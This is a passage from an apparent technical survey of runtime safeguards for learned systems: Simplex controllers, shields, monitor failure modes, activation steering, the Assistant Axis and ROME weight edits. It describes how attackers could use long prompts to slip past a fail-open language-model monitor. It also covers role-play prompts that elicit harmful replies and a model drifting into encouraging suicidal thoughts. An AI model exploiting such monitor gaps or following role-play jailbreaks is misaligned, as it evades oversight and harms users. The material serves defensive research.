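| Images withheld | Share answered | Error rate among answers | Points if *k* = 1 | Points if *k* = 9 |
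|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 10% | 800 | 0 |
| Score above 0.8 | 89.5% | 4.5% | 815 | 495 |
| Score of 0.5 or more | 73% | 1.4% | 710 | 630 |

With a useless score, the error rate would stay at about 10% however many images the system declined to answer. A perfect score would bring the error rate to zero while the system still answered 90% of the images. The best point on the curve depends on how serious an error is. For scores between 0.5 and 0.8, the detector is right 82% of the time, so answering is worthwhile when *k* is 1 but not when it is 9.

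A chatbot can decline to answer, but a car travelling at 20 metres per second keeps moving if its learned component abstains. Physical systems therefore need a safe alternative to that component's output.

### Back-ups, limits and voting

The main international guidance on such alternatives is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), usually cited as TR 5469. Egawa and Mariani (2022), in *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, summarise three of its control measures from a late draft:

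| Measure | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to a back-up | A simpler method without AI is safe, and a detector can show when to switch | Stop a robot arm |
| Supervise within limits | Engineers can work out which actions are safe, in advance or during operation | Cap a robot's speed near people |
| Redundancy with voting | Neither a back-up nor safe limits are available | Let three pedestrian detectors vote |

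The back-up may perform worse than the learned component, and it may simply do nothing if that is safe.

The benefit of voting depends on how much the detectors' errors overlap. Suppose three detectors each miss 1% of pedestrians. If their errors are independent, a majority vote misses about 0.03%. But if all three miss the same 0.5%, perhaps small children far away, the vote will miss at least 0.5%. Egawa and Mariani therefore recommend combining redundancy with diversity, for example different teams, training data, labelling rules and sensors.

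*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) combines the measures in a design for refuelling ships with hydrogen. After a leak, a learned system predicts how the gas will spread and gives the operators confidence bounds. An input guard checks the sensor data, a monitor watches the learned system, and the operators can override the system's predictions. A conventional emergency shutdown acts independently if the hydrogen reaches a flammable concentration. A fault in the guard or the monitor might lead to needless action, but it can't disable the shutdown.

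The prediction and the shutdown are not fully separate, because they use the same sensor readings. If a sensor reads too low, both may come too late.

Flehmig and colleagues put their system at usage level D, TR 5469's category for AI that has no effect on the safety function. This is debatable, because the predictions are meant to let operators act early enough to avoid a shutdown, and ISO/IEC gives a technique that changes how often a safety system has to act as an example of level C, which covers indirect effects.

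ISO/IEC TS 22440, a successor to TR 5469, is still in preparation. The comment period for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains examples, closed on 11 April 2026, when the text was still a committee draft. In October, Flehmig and colleagues described the standard as under development. TR 5469 only describes methods, but Part 1 of the new standard will set requirements, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards body DIN.

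### Switching to a simpler controller

The Simplex architecture, invented by Lui Sha and published in 2001, is a well-known way to switch to a back-up. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains it with two sorting programs. One is fast but too complex to verify, and the other is slow but proven correct. The fast program is only allowed to rearrange the items, so it can't lose or change any. When it finishes, a simple check goes through the list once to see whether it is in order. If the list is out of order or the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts it instead, so the result is always correct, whatever errors the fast program contains.

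A controller's output is harder to check, because there may be no quick way to tell whether a steering command is correct. Simplex uses an easier test, which is whether the simple controller could still recover after the system carries out the command. If it could, Simplex lets the command through, even if it is a poor one. Otherwise the simple controller takes over. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation supervised by Sha, describes the combination as having the safety of one algorithm and the features of the other.

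The Boeing 777 works on this principle. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated, and its secondary controller is based on the control laws of the Boeing 747, which had been in use for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

A learned controller for a car shows why the switch has to come early. At a speed *v*, a car that brakes with a deceleration *a* needs a distance of

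*v*² / (2*a*)

to stop. At 20 metres per second with a deceleration of 8 m/s², this is 25 metres. Suppose the monitor checks the distance to an obstacle every 0.1 seconds and the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond. Up to 0.3 seconds can then pass before the car slows down. If the monitor switches at 25 metres, the car may travel another 6 metres first and hit the obstacle at almost 10 metres per second.

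The learned controller might also accelerate during those 0.3 seconds. At 3 m/s², the car would cover 6.1 metres and reach 20.9 metres per second, from which it needs 27.3 metres to stop. The monitor therefore has to switch while at least 33.4 metres remain, before anything has visibly gone wrong. A wet road that halves the deceleration doubles the braking distance, so a margin proven safe on a dry road is too short.

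Sha lists three properties that engineers must verify: faults in the complex component cannot corrupt the simple one or the switching software, the simple component runs in time, and it works correctly despite every fault the design allows for. Simplex is attractive for large neural networks mainly because none of these properties requires a proof about the learned controller.

### Blocking unsafe actions with a shield

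Simplex hands control to another controller, while a shield can correct a single action and leave the learned controller in charge. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues designed shields for reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. The agent may try dangerous actions during training, so safety measures are needed then too.

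To build a shield, engineers need a formal safety rule and a simplified model of how the environment can respond to each action. A program then solves a game in which the environment always gives the worst response the model allows. This yields the winning region, the set of states from which the agent can stay safe for ever, and the shield blocks any action that might take the agent out of it.

Suppose a robot moves on this grid and must never enter the pit:

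| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Floor | Slope | Ice | Pit |
| B | Floor | Floor | Floor | Floor |

On the floor, the robot can stay where it is or move to a neighbouring cell. On the slope, it always rolls right, onto the ice. On the ice, its chosen move may work, or it may slide right into the pit. The winning region takes four steps to compute:

1. Start with every cell except the pit, A4.
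2. Remove A3, because any action there may end in the pit.
3. Remove A2, because the robot always rolls from there to A3.
4. Check the other five cells. In each, the robot has at least one action that keeps it within the five, so the calculation stops.

The shield then blocks moving right from A1 and moving up from B2, B3 or B4. A simpler rule that blocked only moves straight into the pit would let the robot step from A1 onto the slope, where no action could guarantee its safety.

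The paper's water tank example involves the same planning ahead. The tank holds 100 litres and must never fill up or run dry. Up to 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open, and once opened or closed, the valve must stay that way for at least three seconds. Opening it can therefore add 6 litres before the controller can close it again. At 94 litres that could fill the tank, so the shield blocks the controller from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres.

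Engineers can place the shield before or after the agent. Before the agent, it supplies a list of safe actions to choose from. After the agent, it passes on safe actions and replaces unsafe ones, which also works for a trained controller without retraining it. If the shield always corrects an agent's unsafe actions, the agent may never learn to avoid them, so a shield placed after the agent has to stay in place when training ends.

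Alshiekh and colleagues prove that, as long as the environment behaves as the model allows, a shielded system never breaks the safety rule and the agent always has at least one permitted action. They also prove that the shield blocks an action only if it could lead to a violation in some environment that fits the model. Neither proof depends on how the agent learns or how good it is.

Both proofs depend on the model. If the floor at B4 is wet and the robot can slide into the pit, but the model doesn't include this, the shield will still let the robot enter B4. The shield has to work only in environments that fit the model, so the construction counts any situation outside the model as a win for the agent, and the shield may permit any action there.

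*Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) surveys ways to relax these requirements. A probabilistic shield calculates how likely each action is to keep the system safe and blocks those below a threshold. If the robot slides on the ice only 5% of the time, it can go from A1 over the slope and the ice to B3 with a 95% chance of avoiding the pit. A threshold of 90% allows this trip and one of 99% blocks it. Over 20 such trips, however, the robot has only a 36% chance of avoiding the pit every time.

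Another method in the survey, by Fulton and Platzer, restricts the agent to actions proven safe until the environment visibly departs from the model. After that, the agent may try other actions, and training can guide it back towards states that the model covers. This reduces the risk, but the method no longer guarantees safety.

The other difficulty is that a shield computed in advance has to store the safe actions for every reachable state, which is impractical in large environments. Könighofer and colleagues describe an alternative that runs between the agent's decisions and looks only a limited number of steps ahead. This calculation is not guaranteed to finish within a set time, so it suits only agents that can safely wait for the result.

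### When the monitor fails or is late

Any monitor can crash, take too long or return an undefined score, so engineers have to decide beforehand what the system will do when that happens. A fail-open system carries on as if the monitor had found nothing, while a fail-closed system stops as if the monitor had raised an alarm.

Suppose a misuse monitor for a language model catches 90% of attacks but times out on 1% of requests at random. If the system fails open, letting those requests through, the share of attacks caught drops only to 89.1%. If it fails closed, it refuses 1% of harmless requests, 20 times the refusal rate Anthropic measured for its newer classifier system. But timeouts are not always random. If very long prompts slow the monitor, attackers can use them to get past a fail-open system, or to overload a fail-closed one and block everyone else.

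The timing of a warning also depends on whether the model waits for the monitor. An inline monitor has to finish before the model continues, so it can stop the next token but may slow the response. An asynchronous monitor runs alongside the model and causes little delay, but its warning may come after the user has read the text or an agent has carried out a command.

*Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes open-source software that supports both arrangements for probes on language models. For an inline probe, engineers can set a time limit and choose whether the system fails open or closed. Khatri recommends failing open for quality monitors, and failing closed where unchecked text is worse than a cut-off answer.

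To measure the effect of a slow asynchronous probe, Khatri attached one to GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on a laptop. The probe took 100 milliseconds per token, about twice as long as the model itself, and could keep only four tokens waiting. These are the results for each way of handling a full queue:

| When the queue is full | Tokens checked, out of 1,008 | Tokens generated per second |
|---|---|---|
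| Discard the oldest waiting token | 479 | 20.6 |
| Discard the newest token | 503 | 19.7 |
| Make the model wait | 1,008 | 9.9 |

Without a probe, the model generated 21.3 tokens per second. The system therefore had to either run at half speed or discard half its evidence, and a harmful passage of a few tokens could fall entirely within the discarded half. Ordinary probes added much less delay. Eight small neural networks running inline added 1.28 milliseconds per token, or about 2.7%. The percentage would probably be higher on a GPU, where the model takes less time per token, but Khatri has not measured this.

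Serving many users at once causes further delays. In vLLM, a widely used serving system, an inline alarm stops a request only at the next scheduling step, so the model generates at least one more token, and sometimes a few. Waiting for a slow probe holds up every request in the same batch.

The safeguards can also fail. After five timeouts or errors in a row, Undercurrent removes the probe's time limit and logs a warning. The system then waits for the probe to finish, so one that never does could block requests indefinitely. An operator would also need an outside time limit.

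A chatbot that fails closed leaves an answer unfinished, but a car that does so might brake hard in traffic, and SMIRK's designers treated needless braking as potentially fatal. The right response to a failed monitor may therefore be to slow down gradually or hand over to another system, and engineers have to show that this response is safe too.

In robots that use foundation models (large general-purpose models, including language models), a learned component often supplies the information about the system's state that Simplex and shields rely on. If the camera network misses a pedestrian, the switching rule calculates a safe distance to the wrong object. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* proposes that such components report "unknown" or "degraded" when data is missing, uncertainty is too high or their working assumptions no longer hold. They should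 also state how long each observation remains valid. If a vehicle is moving at 20 metres per second towards a stationary object, a distance measured half a second ago is wrong by 10 metres.

The paper recommends a Simplex design in which a monitor and a verified controller limit what the learned controller can do. The paper is a research agenda without test results, but the grid example shows how a shield could use an uncertain report. If the robot could be in either A1 or B1, the shield should permit only actions that are safe from both cells. Moving right is safe from B1 but not from A1, so the shield blocks it, but the robot can still stay where it is.

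Conformal prediction could supply these sets of possible cells, and the paper cites work that uses it to bound perception errors. The shield's proof would then apply only when the set contains the robot's true position. Whenever the set omits that position, the shield might permit an unsafe action, though not every omission would lead to an accident.

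## How steering changes a model's activations or weights

Steering changes a model's activations while it runs, and a weight edit permanently changes the weights used to compute them. Back-up controllers and shields, by contrast, limit what a learned component can do without changing its internal computation. Most steering and weight-editing methods assume that a behaviour corresponds to a direction in the space of hidden states.

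### Behaviours as directions

A hidden state of two numbers is a point on a sheet of paper, and a direction is an arrow on the same sheet. The point's projection onto the arrow measures how far it lies in that direction. For a hidden state *h* and a direction *v* of length 1, the projection is

*v* · *h* = *v*₁*h*₁ + *v*₂*h*₂ + …

The projection of *h* = (1, 2) onto the direction *v* = (0.6, 0.8) is 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2. If the direction stood for flattery, a projection of 2.2 would mean more flattery than a projection of 0.5.

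The linear representation hypothesis holds that language models represent high-level concepts as vectors. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) takes two more precise claims from Chris Olah of Anthropic. "Composition as addition" means that a model represents informal feedback by adding a vector for feedback to a vector for informality. "Intensity as scaling" means that a stronger or more certain concept has a longer vector. A text that is only probably about Monday would have a shorter "Monday" vector than one that names the day.

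Some of the evidence for the hypothesis is older than large language models. Word2Vec, a small network from 2013, learned one vector per word, and "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gave a vector close to the one for "queen". *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) traces the hypothesis back to such word vectors and cites later studies that found directions for truthfulness, refusal and sentiment. The success of linear probes also fits the hypothesis. Moving the hidden state along the direction and seeing whether the behaviour changes is a better test, though, because a probe can pick up information that the model never uses.

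### Making a steering vector from paired examples

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues described a simple way to steer a model by changing its activations in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023). They ran two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", through a model and subtracted one set of activations from the other at a single layer. They then added the difference to the activations near the start of other prompts, which changed the tone of the text that followed. They tried many pairs before finding ones that worked, and for each of these they published the most compelling of the first three results, so their examples are weak evidence of how often a new pair would work.

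"Love" and "Hate" differ in more than sentiment. They have different spellings and typical neighbours, and all of this ends up in the difference. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues reduced the problem in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) by averaging over hundreds of pairs. The method has five steps:

1. Write pairs of texts that differ only in the behaviour of interest, for example the same multiple-choice question followed by the letter of a refusal or of a helpful answer.
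2. Run both texts through the model and store the hidden state of the last token at every layer.
3. Subtract the hidden state without the behaviour from the one with it.
4. Average the differences at each layer.
5. Add a multiple of one layer's average to that layer's hidden states while the model writes its answer.

In symbols, for *n* pairs the steering vector is

*v* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ (*h*ᵢ⁺ − *h*ᵢ⁻)

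Suppose the first pair has hidden states of (2.0, 3.0) and (1.2, 1.8), and the second has (1.5, 1.0) and (1.1, 0.6). The differences are (0.8, 1.2) and (0.4, 0.4), and their average is (0.6, 0.8). Averaging over 400 pairs shrinks differences that vary at random between pairs to about a twentieth of their size in a single pair. Differences that every pair shares remain, so if all the refusals were also the shorter answers, the vector would partly represent length.

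Engineers choose which layer to steer by trying different ones. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) describes testing every layer of three Llama 2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, one layer at a time. That study applies the vector at every token position, while Panickssery and colleagues left the prompt's own tokens unchanged.

Other ways to get a direction from the same pairs include taking the direction in which the differences vary most and using the weights of a probe trained to tell the two groups apart. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation* (2025) proves that the mean difference is the best choice for moving examples without the behaviour towards those with it. When closeness is measured by squared distance, this follows because the single vector that minimises the total squared distance between shifted examples and their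 partners is the average difference between partners. A probe is instead trained to separate the two groups, which it can do well by relying on one activation that differs slightly but very consistently.

### Adding, removing and capping

Once engineers have a direction *v* of length 1, they can use it in three main ways:

- Adding it with a strength α gives *h* + α*v*. A negative strength subtracts it.
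- Removing it gives *h* − (*v* · *h*)*v*, which makes the projection zero.
- Capping the projection at a limit τ gives *h* − max(*v* · *h* − τ, 0)*v*, which changes only the hidden states above the limit.

Here is the effect on two hidden states, with the direction (0.6, 0.8):

| Operation | (1, 2), projection 2.2 | (0.5, 0.25), projection 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract once | (0.4, 1.2), projection 1.2 | (−0.1, −0.55), projection −0.5 |
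| Remove | (−0.32, 0.24), projection 0 | (0.2, −0.15), projection 0 |
| Cap at 1.5 | (0.58, 1.44), projection 1.5 | (0.5, 0.25), unchanged |

If the direction represents flattery, subtraction makes the first answer less flattering but may make the second one rude, because its projection was already small. Removal avoids this overshoot but erases differences that the model may need, such as whether a user's text deserves praise. Capping leaves the second answer unchanged, but someone must first measure the normal range. Ranger's limits for hardware faults also require this measurement, although they apply to each activation separately, while the cap here applies to a combination of all of them.

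### Where the linear picture fails

The operations are linear, but the layers that receive the altered hidden state are nonlinear. Hewitt used gradient descent, the usual training procedure, to find a single steering vector that produced four different behaviours, including writing with negative sentiment, at four different strengths. Under "intensity as scaling", a longer vector should only have produced more of the same behaviour.

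A toy example shows how increasing a steering vector's strength can replace one behaviour with another. Suppose a vector with strength *s* reaches two later units. The first adds max(0, *s* − 1) to the score for behaviour A. The second adds max(0, *s* − 2) to the score for behaviour B and subtracts three times that amount from A's score. At a strength of 1.5, A scores 0.5 and B scores 0. At a strength of 3, A scores 2 − 3 = −1 and B scores 1.

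In a second experiment, Hewitt found two vectors that each steered the model towards a different task, while their sum steered it towards an unrelated third. This contradicts "composition as addition", the idea that adding vectors combines their effects.

One objection is that Hewitt searched for vectors with these odd properties, and an ordinary mean difference might behave better. Hewitt answers that nobody has defined what makes one vector more natural than another, and that vectors found by gradient descent generally steer better than mean differences do. He accepts that some directions may act linearly in some contexts. His result implies that an engineer who has tested steering strengths of 1 and 2 can't infer what a strength of 4 will do, but it doesn't show that steering fails.

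Some models represent the days of the week as a ring, which needs at least two directions. Braun tested contrastive activation addition on 36 behaviours and found that it worked more reliably where the direction separated the positive and negative examples well. This suggests that a single direction approximates some behaviours well and others poorly.

### Steering towards truthful answers

In *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), Li, Patel and colleagues ran one of the first experiments to steer a model for a safety-relevant property, in this case truthfulness. For every attention head, a separate unit within an attention step, they trained a probe to tell true answers from false ones and measured its accuracy on a validation set. Only a minority of heads seemed closely related to truthfulness, so they changed only those whose probes were most accurate.

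For each chosen head with output *x*, the method computes

*x* + ασ*θ*

at every step of the answer. Here *θ* is the truthful direction for that head, σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along it, and α is a strength shared by all heads. If σ is 0.2 in one head and 0.6 in another, a strength of 5 shifts the first by 1 and the second by 3. Each head therefore moves by the same amount relative to its normal variation.

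This method raised the score of Alpaca, a small chat model of the time, from 32.5% to 65.1% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. The steering directions came from other questions in the same benchmark, so the result is better evidence that the method helps a model avoid popular misconceptions than that it makes a model more truthful in general. Alpaca is also far weaker than the models of 2026.

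### Persona vectors and their use in training

Steering can also target character traits, such as sycophancy, which is excessive agreement with the user. Chen, Arditi and colleagues published a method in 2025 that needs only a trait's name and description. A language model writes instructions that encourage the trait, instructions that discourage it, and questions that should get different answers under the two sets of instructions. The persona vector is the mean difference between the hidden states of answers that show the trait and answers that do not. Engineers can monitor the projection of hidden states onto this vector or use the vector for steering.

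Engineers can also steer a model while fine-tuning it. To prevent the model from learning a trait, they add the vector for that trait during training, rather than subtract it, and stop adding it afterwards. Suppose the model's activations have a projection of 1 onto the flattery vector, and the training examples contain flattering answers that require a projection of 3. Ordinary training would adjust the weights to raise the projection by 2. If engineers add that 2 by steering, the examples no longer push the weights in that direction, and the projection returns to about 1 when the steering stops.

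Chen and colleagues found that this preserved the model's general abilities better than training normally and subtracting the vector later. The toy numbers describe a case where flattery is the only thing the examples change and the vector captures all of it. If the vector captures only part of it, training will still teach the model some flattery.

### Capping along the Assistant Axis

Chatbots normally answer as a helpful assistant, a character they learn in post-training, but they can slip out of that role. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a direction that measures this in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B:

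1. They listed 275 characters, from reviewers and lawyers to ghosts and pirates, and had a language model write five instructions for playing each one.
2. They combined every instruction with 240 questions, which gave 1,200 answers per character.
3. A language model judged whether each answer stayed in character, and they dropped those that did not.
4. They averaged the hidden states of the remaining answers to get a vector for each character.
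5. They subtracted the average of the fully played characters from the average for the model's ordinary answers. The result is the Assistant Axis.

The direction along which the character vectors differed most, calculated separately, was roughly the same as the axis. The cosine similarity between the two was above 0.71 at the middle layer of all three models (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle). Steering away from the assistant end made Qwen introduce itself as a human software developer with ten years of experience. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

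The models also moved along the axis without steering. In simulated conversations, they stayed near the assistant end when the topic was coding or writing, but drifted away when users discussed emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. A reply's position depended mostly on the user's latest message, whose content predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in position but only 10% of the variation in how far the reply moved from the previous one.

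Distance from the assistant end does not reliably indicate harm. When the models played a character and then received a harmful request, the correlation between position and harmful replies was only 0.39 to 0.52. Angels and demons were about equally far from the assistant end, but the demons gave more harmful replies.

Lu and colleagues cap the projection from below, because the danger is too little of the assistant. At each chosen layer they compute

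*h* − *v* × min(*v* · *h* − τ, 0)

The hidden state (1, 2) has a projection of 2.2 onto the direction (0.6, 0.8), which is 0.3 below the lower limit of 2.5. The operation adds 0.3 times the direction and gives (1.18, 2.24). It doesn't change a hidden state whose projection is already above 2.5.

To set the limit, the researchers measured the projections of about 912,000 answers from the three models, some in character and some not. The 25th percentile worked best as the limit, and it was close to the average for ordinary assistant answers. They also had to cap several neighbouring layers at once, 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama.

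The test used 1,100 prompts that ask a model to play someone willing to help with a harmful request. Such prompts had succeeded 65% to 89% of the time on the three unsteered models. Capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama. It did not lower scores on four benchmarks of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, and some scores rose slightly.

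If the role-play had succeeded 65% of the time, a 60% reduction would still leave a success rate of 26%. The same harmful questions without the role-play got harmful answers at most 4.5% of the time, so capping removes only part of what the role-play adds. The researchers also used these same tests to pick the best of many combinations of layers and limits, which probably makes the result look better than it is. They then checked their choice on individual conversations. In one, Llama drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts in a simulated user in distress, and capping mitigated this.

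### Features and single neurons

All these directions depend on somebody choosing a behaviour and collecting examples of it. A sparse autoencoder instead produces a whole dictionary of directions without labels. It is a network trained to rewrite each hidden state as a sum,

*h* ≈ *b* + *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + …

where *b* is a constant vector, the directions *d*ᵢ form the dictionary and nearly all the amounts *a*ᵢ are zero for any given input. The dictionary can have many times more directions, called features, than the hidden state has numbers. Engineers label a feature by looking at the texts on which its amount is high, and steer by raising or lowering that amount.

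This kind of label describes what activates a feature, which may differ from what the feature causes. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) includes preliminary work suggesting that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether the feature will steer behaviour.

Neurons are units the model already has. In a language model, the term usually means the units in the small network within each layer. Each neuron adds its activation times a fixed vector to the hidden state, so it has a built-in steering vector and a rule for when to apply it. Researchers long avoided neurons because a single neuron often responds to unrelated texts.

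Some of these cases are less puzzling when we look at what the neurons add. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that responds to a passage about a password-cracking program and to one about the author of a Gospel. It adds the name "John" in both, since the program is called John the Ripper. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the sampled cases.

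Researchers at the company Goodfire reached a similar view from different experiments. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on every pass through a version of Qwen3.6, and the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. Another model used these descriptions to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage, though the comparison passages were random text, which makes the task easier.

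*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tests steering with neurons from open models. Shone and Dunlap chose the neurons using the passages that activate them, automatic descriptions and their contributions to the output. The neurons' vectors steered behaviour about as well as trained methods, without training or labelled examples. For detection, the neurons usually did worse than classifiers trained on labels.

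Choosing the right neuron takes work, because most have no striking effect when pushed alone. The *Neuron Persona Library* records how Qwen3-8B replied to "Who are you?" with each of its 442,368 neurons pushed up and then down. The model identified itself as something other than an AI in 34,220 of 884,736 replies, or 3.9%. For example, it identified itself as a smallpox virus when one neuron in layer 7 was pushed up.

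The vector added in these pushes was at first 1.25 times as long as a typical hidden state and was shortened only if the reply was incoherent. Because the pushes were so large, the replies are a poor guide to what a neuron does in normal operation. About a third of the replies under strong pushes also changed when only the batch changed, although 536 of 580 clear personas reappeared in all three batch arrangements tested.

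### Comparison with prompting and fine-tuning

Users can also change a model's behaviour by prompting it. AxBench, a benchmark that Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues introduced in 2025, compares steering with prompting and fine-tuning. Each method must make the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 include a given concept in their answers to ordinary instructions. A language model then scores each answer 0, 1 or 2 separately for expressing the concept, following the instruction and fluency.

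The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero. An answer that mentions the concept in every sentence and ignores the question therefore scores nothing. These are average scores for some of the methods:

| Method | Score, out of 2 |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for steering | 0.543 |
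| Mean difference | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 |
| Weights of a linear probe | 0.098 |

Prompting clearly outperformed the other methods. Among the methods that use a single direction, the one trained to change the output did best, which is consistent with Hewitt's point about gradient descent. The probe came last, so a direction that detects a concept well may be of little use for producing it.

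The low score for sparse autoencoders was partly due to how the benchmark chose features. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labelled examples to help select and label features, and got close to LoRA's score on the same benchmark. However, this gave up the method's main attraction, that it needed no labels. LoRA also scored well below prompting in the original results.

AxBench measures how well a method can introduce a concept that a cooperative user wants, which is close to an ideal task for prompting. Its results are weaker evidence against steering when an attacker writes the prompt, as with the role-play prompts that Lu and colleagues used, because the attacker has no access to the activations.

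### Rewriting a fact in the weights

Activation steering affects a model only while an engineer applies it, but a weight edit stays in the model and in every copy made from it. The best-known weight-editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), changes one fact stored in the weights. Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022).

ROME treats a weight matrix as a memory that turns keys into values. As *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) explains, this view works for any linear transformation, so the method also applies to language models that are not transformers. In a transformer, the matrix is the second one in a layer's small network. To move the Space Needle from Seattle to Rome, an engineer would:

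1. Run a sentence about the Space Needle and record the input to the matrix at the last token of the name. This is the key *k*.
2. Use gradient descent to find an output *t* that makes the model answer "Rome".
3. Change the matrix *W* so that it turns *k* into *t*.

The simplest change that does this is

*W*′ = *W* + *u* *k*ᵀ / (*k* · *k*), where *u* = *t* − *Wk*

ROME's own formula also takes into account which keys are common, so as to disturb them less.

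Suppose *W* has the rows (2, 0) and (0, 1), the key is (1, 2) and the target is (5, 2). The old output is (2, 2), so *u* is (3, 0). The edit adds (0.6, 1.2) to the first row and nothing to the second, which gives (2.6, 1.2) and (0, 1). The key now produces (2.6 + 2.4, 2) = (5, 2), which matches the target. A key at right angles to it, (2, −1), still produces (4, −1). But the output for the overlapping key (1, 1), perhaps for another tower, changes from (2, 1) to (3.8, 1).

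In tests on GPT-2 XL, the edited model preferred the new answer almost every time, and 96% of the time when the question was reworded. For related subjects that the edit should not have affected, it preferred the true answer 75% of the time, down from 78% before the edit.

Editing one fact with ROME does not change everything that follows from it. The edits work in one direction, so a model edited to place the Space Needle in another city may still name it when asked for Seattle's landmark. Meng and colleagues presented ROME as a tool for studying how models store knowledge, and later developed a version that edits many facts at once. They also warned that a model will make up plausible new facts even after a successful edit.

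### A weight edit as built-in steering

For any input *x*, the added matrix contributes *u* × (*k* · *x*)/(*k* · *k*), which is the fixed vector *u* with a strength that depends on the input. ROME therefore amounts to adding a steering vector when the subject comes up. In the example, the strength is 1 for the edited key, 0 for the key at right angles to it and 0.6 for the overlapping one.

The same equivalence explains a widely discussed result from late 2026. Researchers asked GPT-6 Astra to improve the mathematical ability of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model, and it did so by rewriting some of the weights without any training. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) analysed the edit in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*. Astra had found that Qwen often got stuck in loops, so it wrote short synthetic texts with and without repetition and computed a direction from the difference.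 Its edit pushed the activations along that direction with a strength that depended linearly on the activations.

Knowing this, Wang and colleagues could improve the edit by training the part that sets the strength. They also found that Astra's synthetic texts gave a much better direction than Qwen's real answers. The real answers presumably differ in many ways besides looping, a problem that carefully matched pairs avoid.

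Every row of the matrix that ROME adds to a layer's weights is a multiple of the same row, and *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows how to use this property to identify the edited layer. This could help an auditor who suspects that someone has planted a false fact.

### Where a model stores a fact and where to edit it

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose which layers to edit. They added enough noise to the subject's name that the model no longer gave the correct answer, then restored the original hidden state one location at a time. Restoring it at certain middle layers brought the answer back, which suggested that the model stores the fact there and that those are the layers to edit.

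Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested that second step in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) and found they could change a fact by editing layers other than the ones causal tracing had identified. When they replaced one fact with another, the tracing results did not help identify the best layer to edit. In one of several variants of the task, tracing was somewhat related to success, but which layer they edited predicted success far better.

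One likely reason is that each layer adds its output to a running total. If layer 17 contributes "Seattle", an edit at another layer can add enough "Rome" to outweigh it without removing the original fact. The best layer for overriding a fact therefore depends on how later layers process the addition, which causal tracing does not measure.

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) examines whether a successful edit shows where a model stores something. It found that this is mostly not the case, because the best possible edits at randomly chosen places could work as well as retraining the whole model.

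Part of the difficulty may be that a fact has no single location. In the first part of their neuron study, Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong. Those neurons generally represented related concepts, so an engineer can still see how the model recalls the fact. In the second part, they examined models that others had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

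## How reliably steering works and what else it changes

Most results on steering are averages over many prompts, and an average can improve while many single answers get worse. Suppose engineers steer a model towards admitting uncertainty and test it on six questions. Each question has two possible answers, only one of which admits uncertainty. The score is the logit of that answer minus the logit of the other, so the model gives the desired answer when the score is above zero. These numbers are invented:

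| Question | Score before | Score after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | 2.0 | +3.0 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 1.5 | +2.0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 2.0 | +1.5 |
| 4 | −2.0 | −1.0 | +1.0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| 6 | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Steering raised the log-odds of the desired answer by an average of 1.0, which corresponds to multiplying the odds by about 2.7. But it made the desired answer less likely on questions 5 and 6, a third of the cases, and on question 5 the model switched to the other answer. On question 4, steering made the desired answer more likely, but not enough for the model to switch to it. The number of desired answers rose only from three to four.

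For a question *x* with desired answer *y*⁺ and other answer *y*⁻, the score is

*m*(*x*) = logit(*y*⁺) − logit(*y*⁻)

and the steering effect size is

Δ*m*(*x*) = *m*(*x*) with steering − *m*(*x*) without steering

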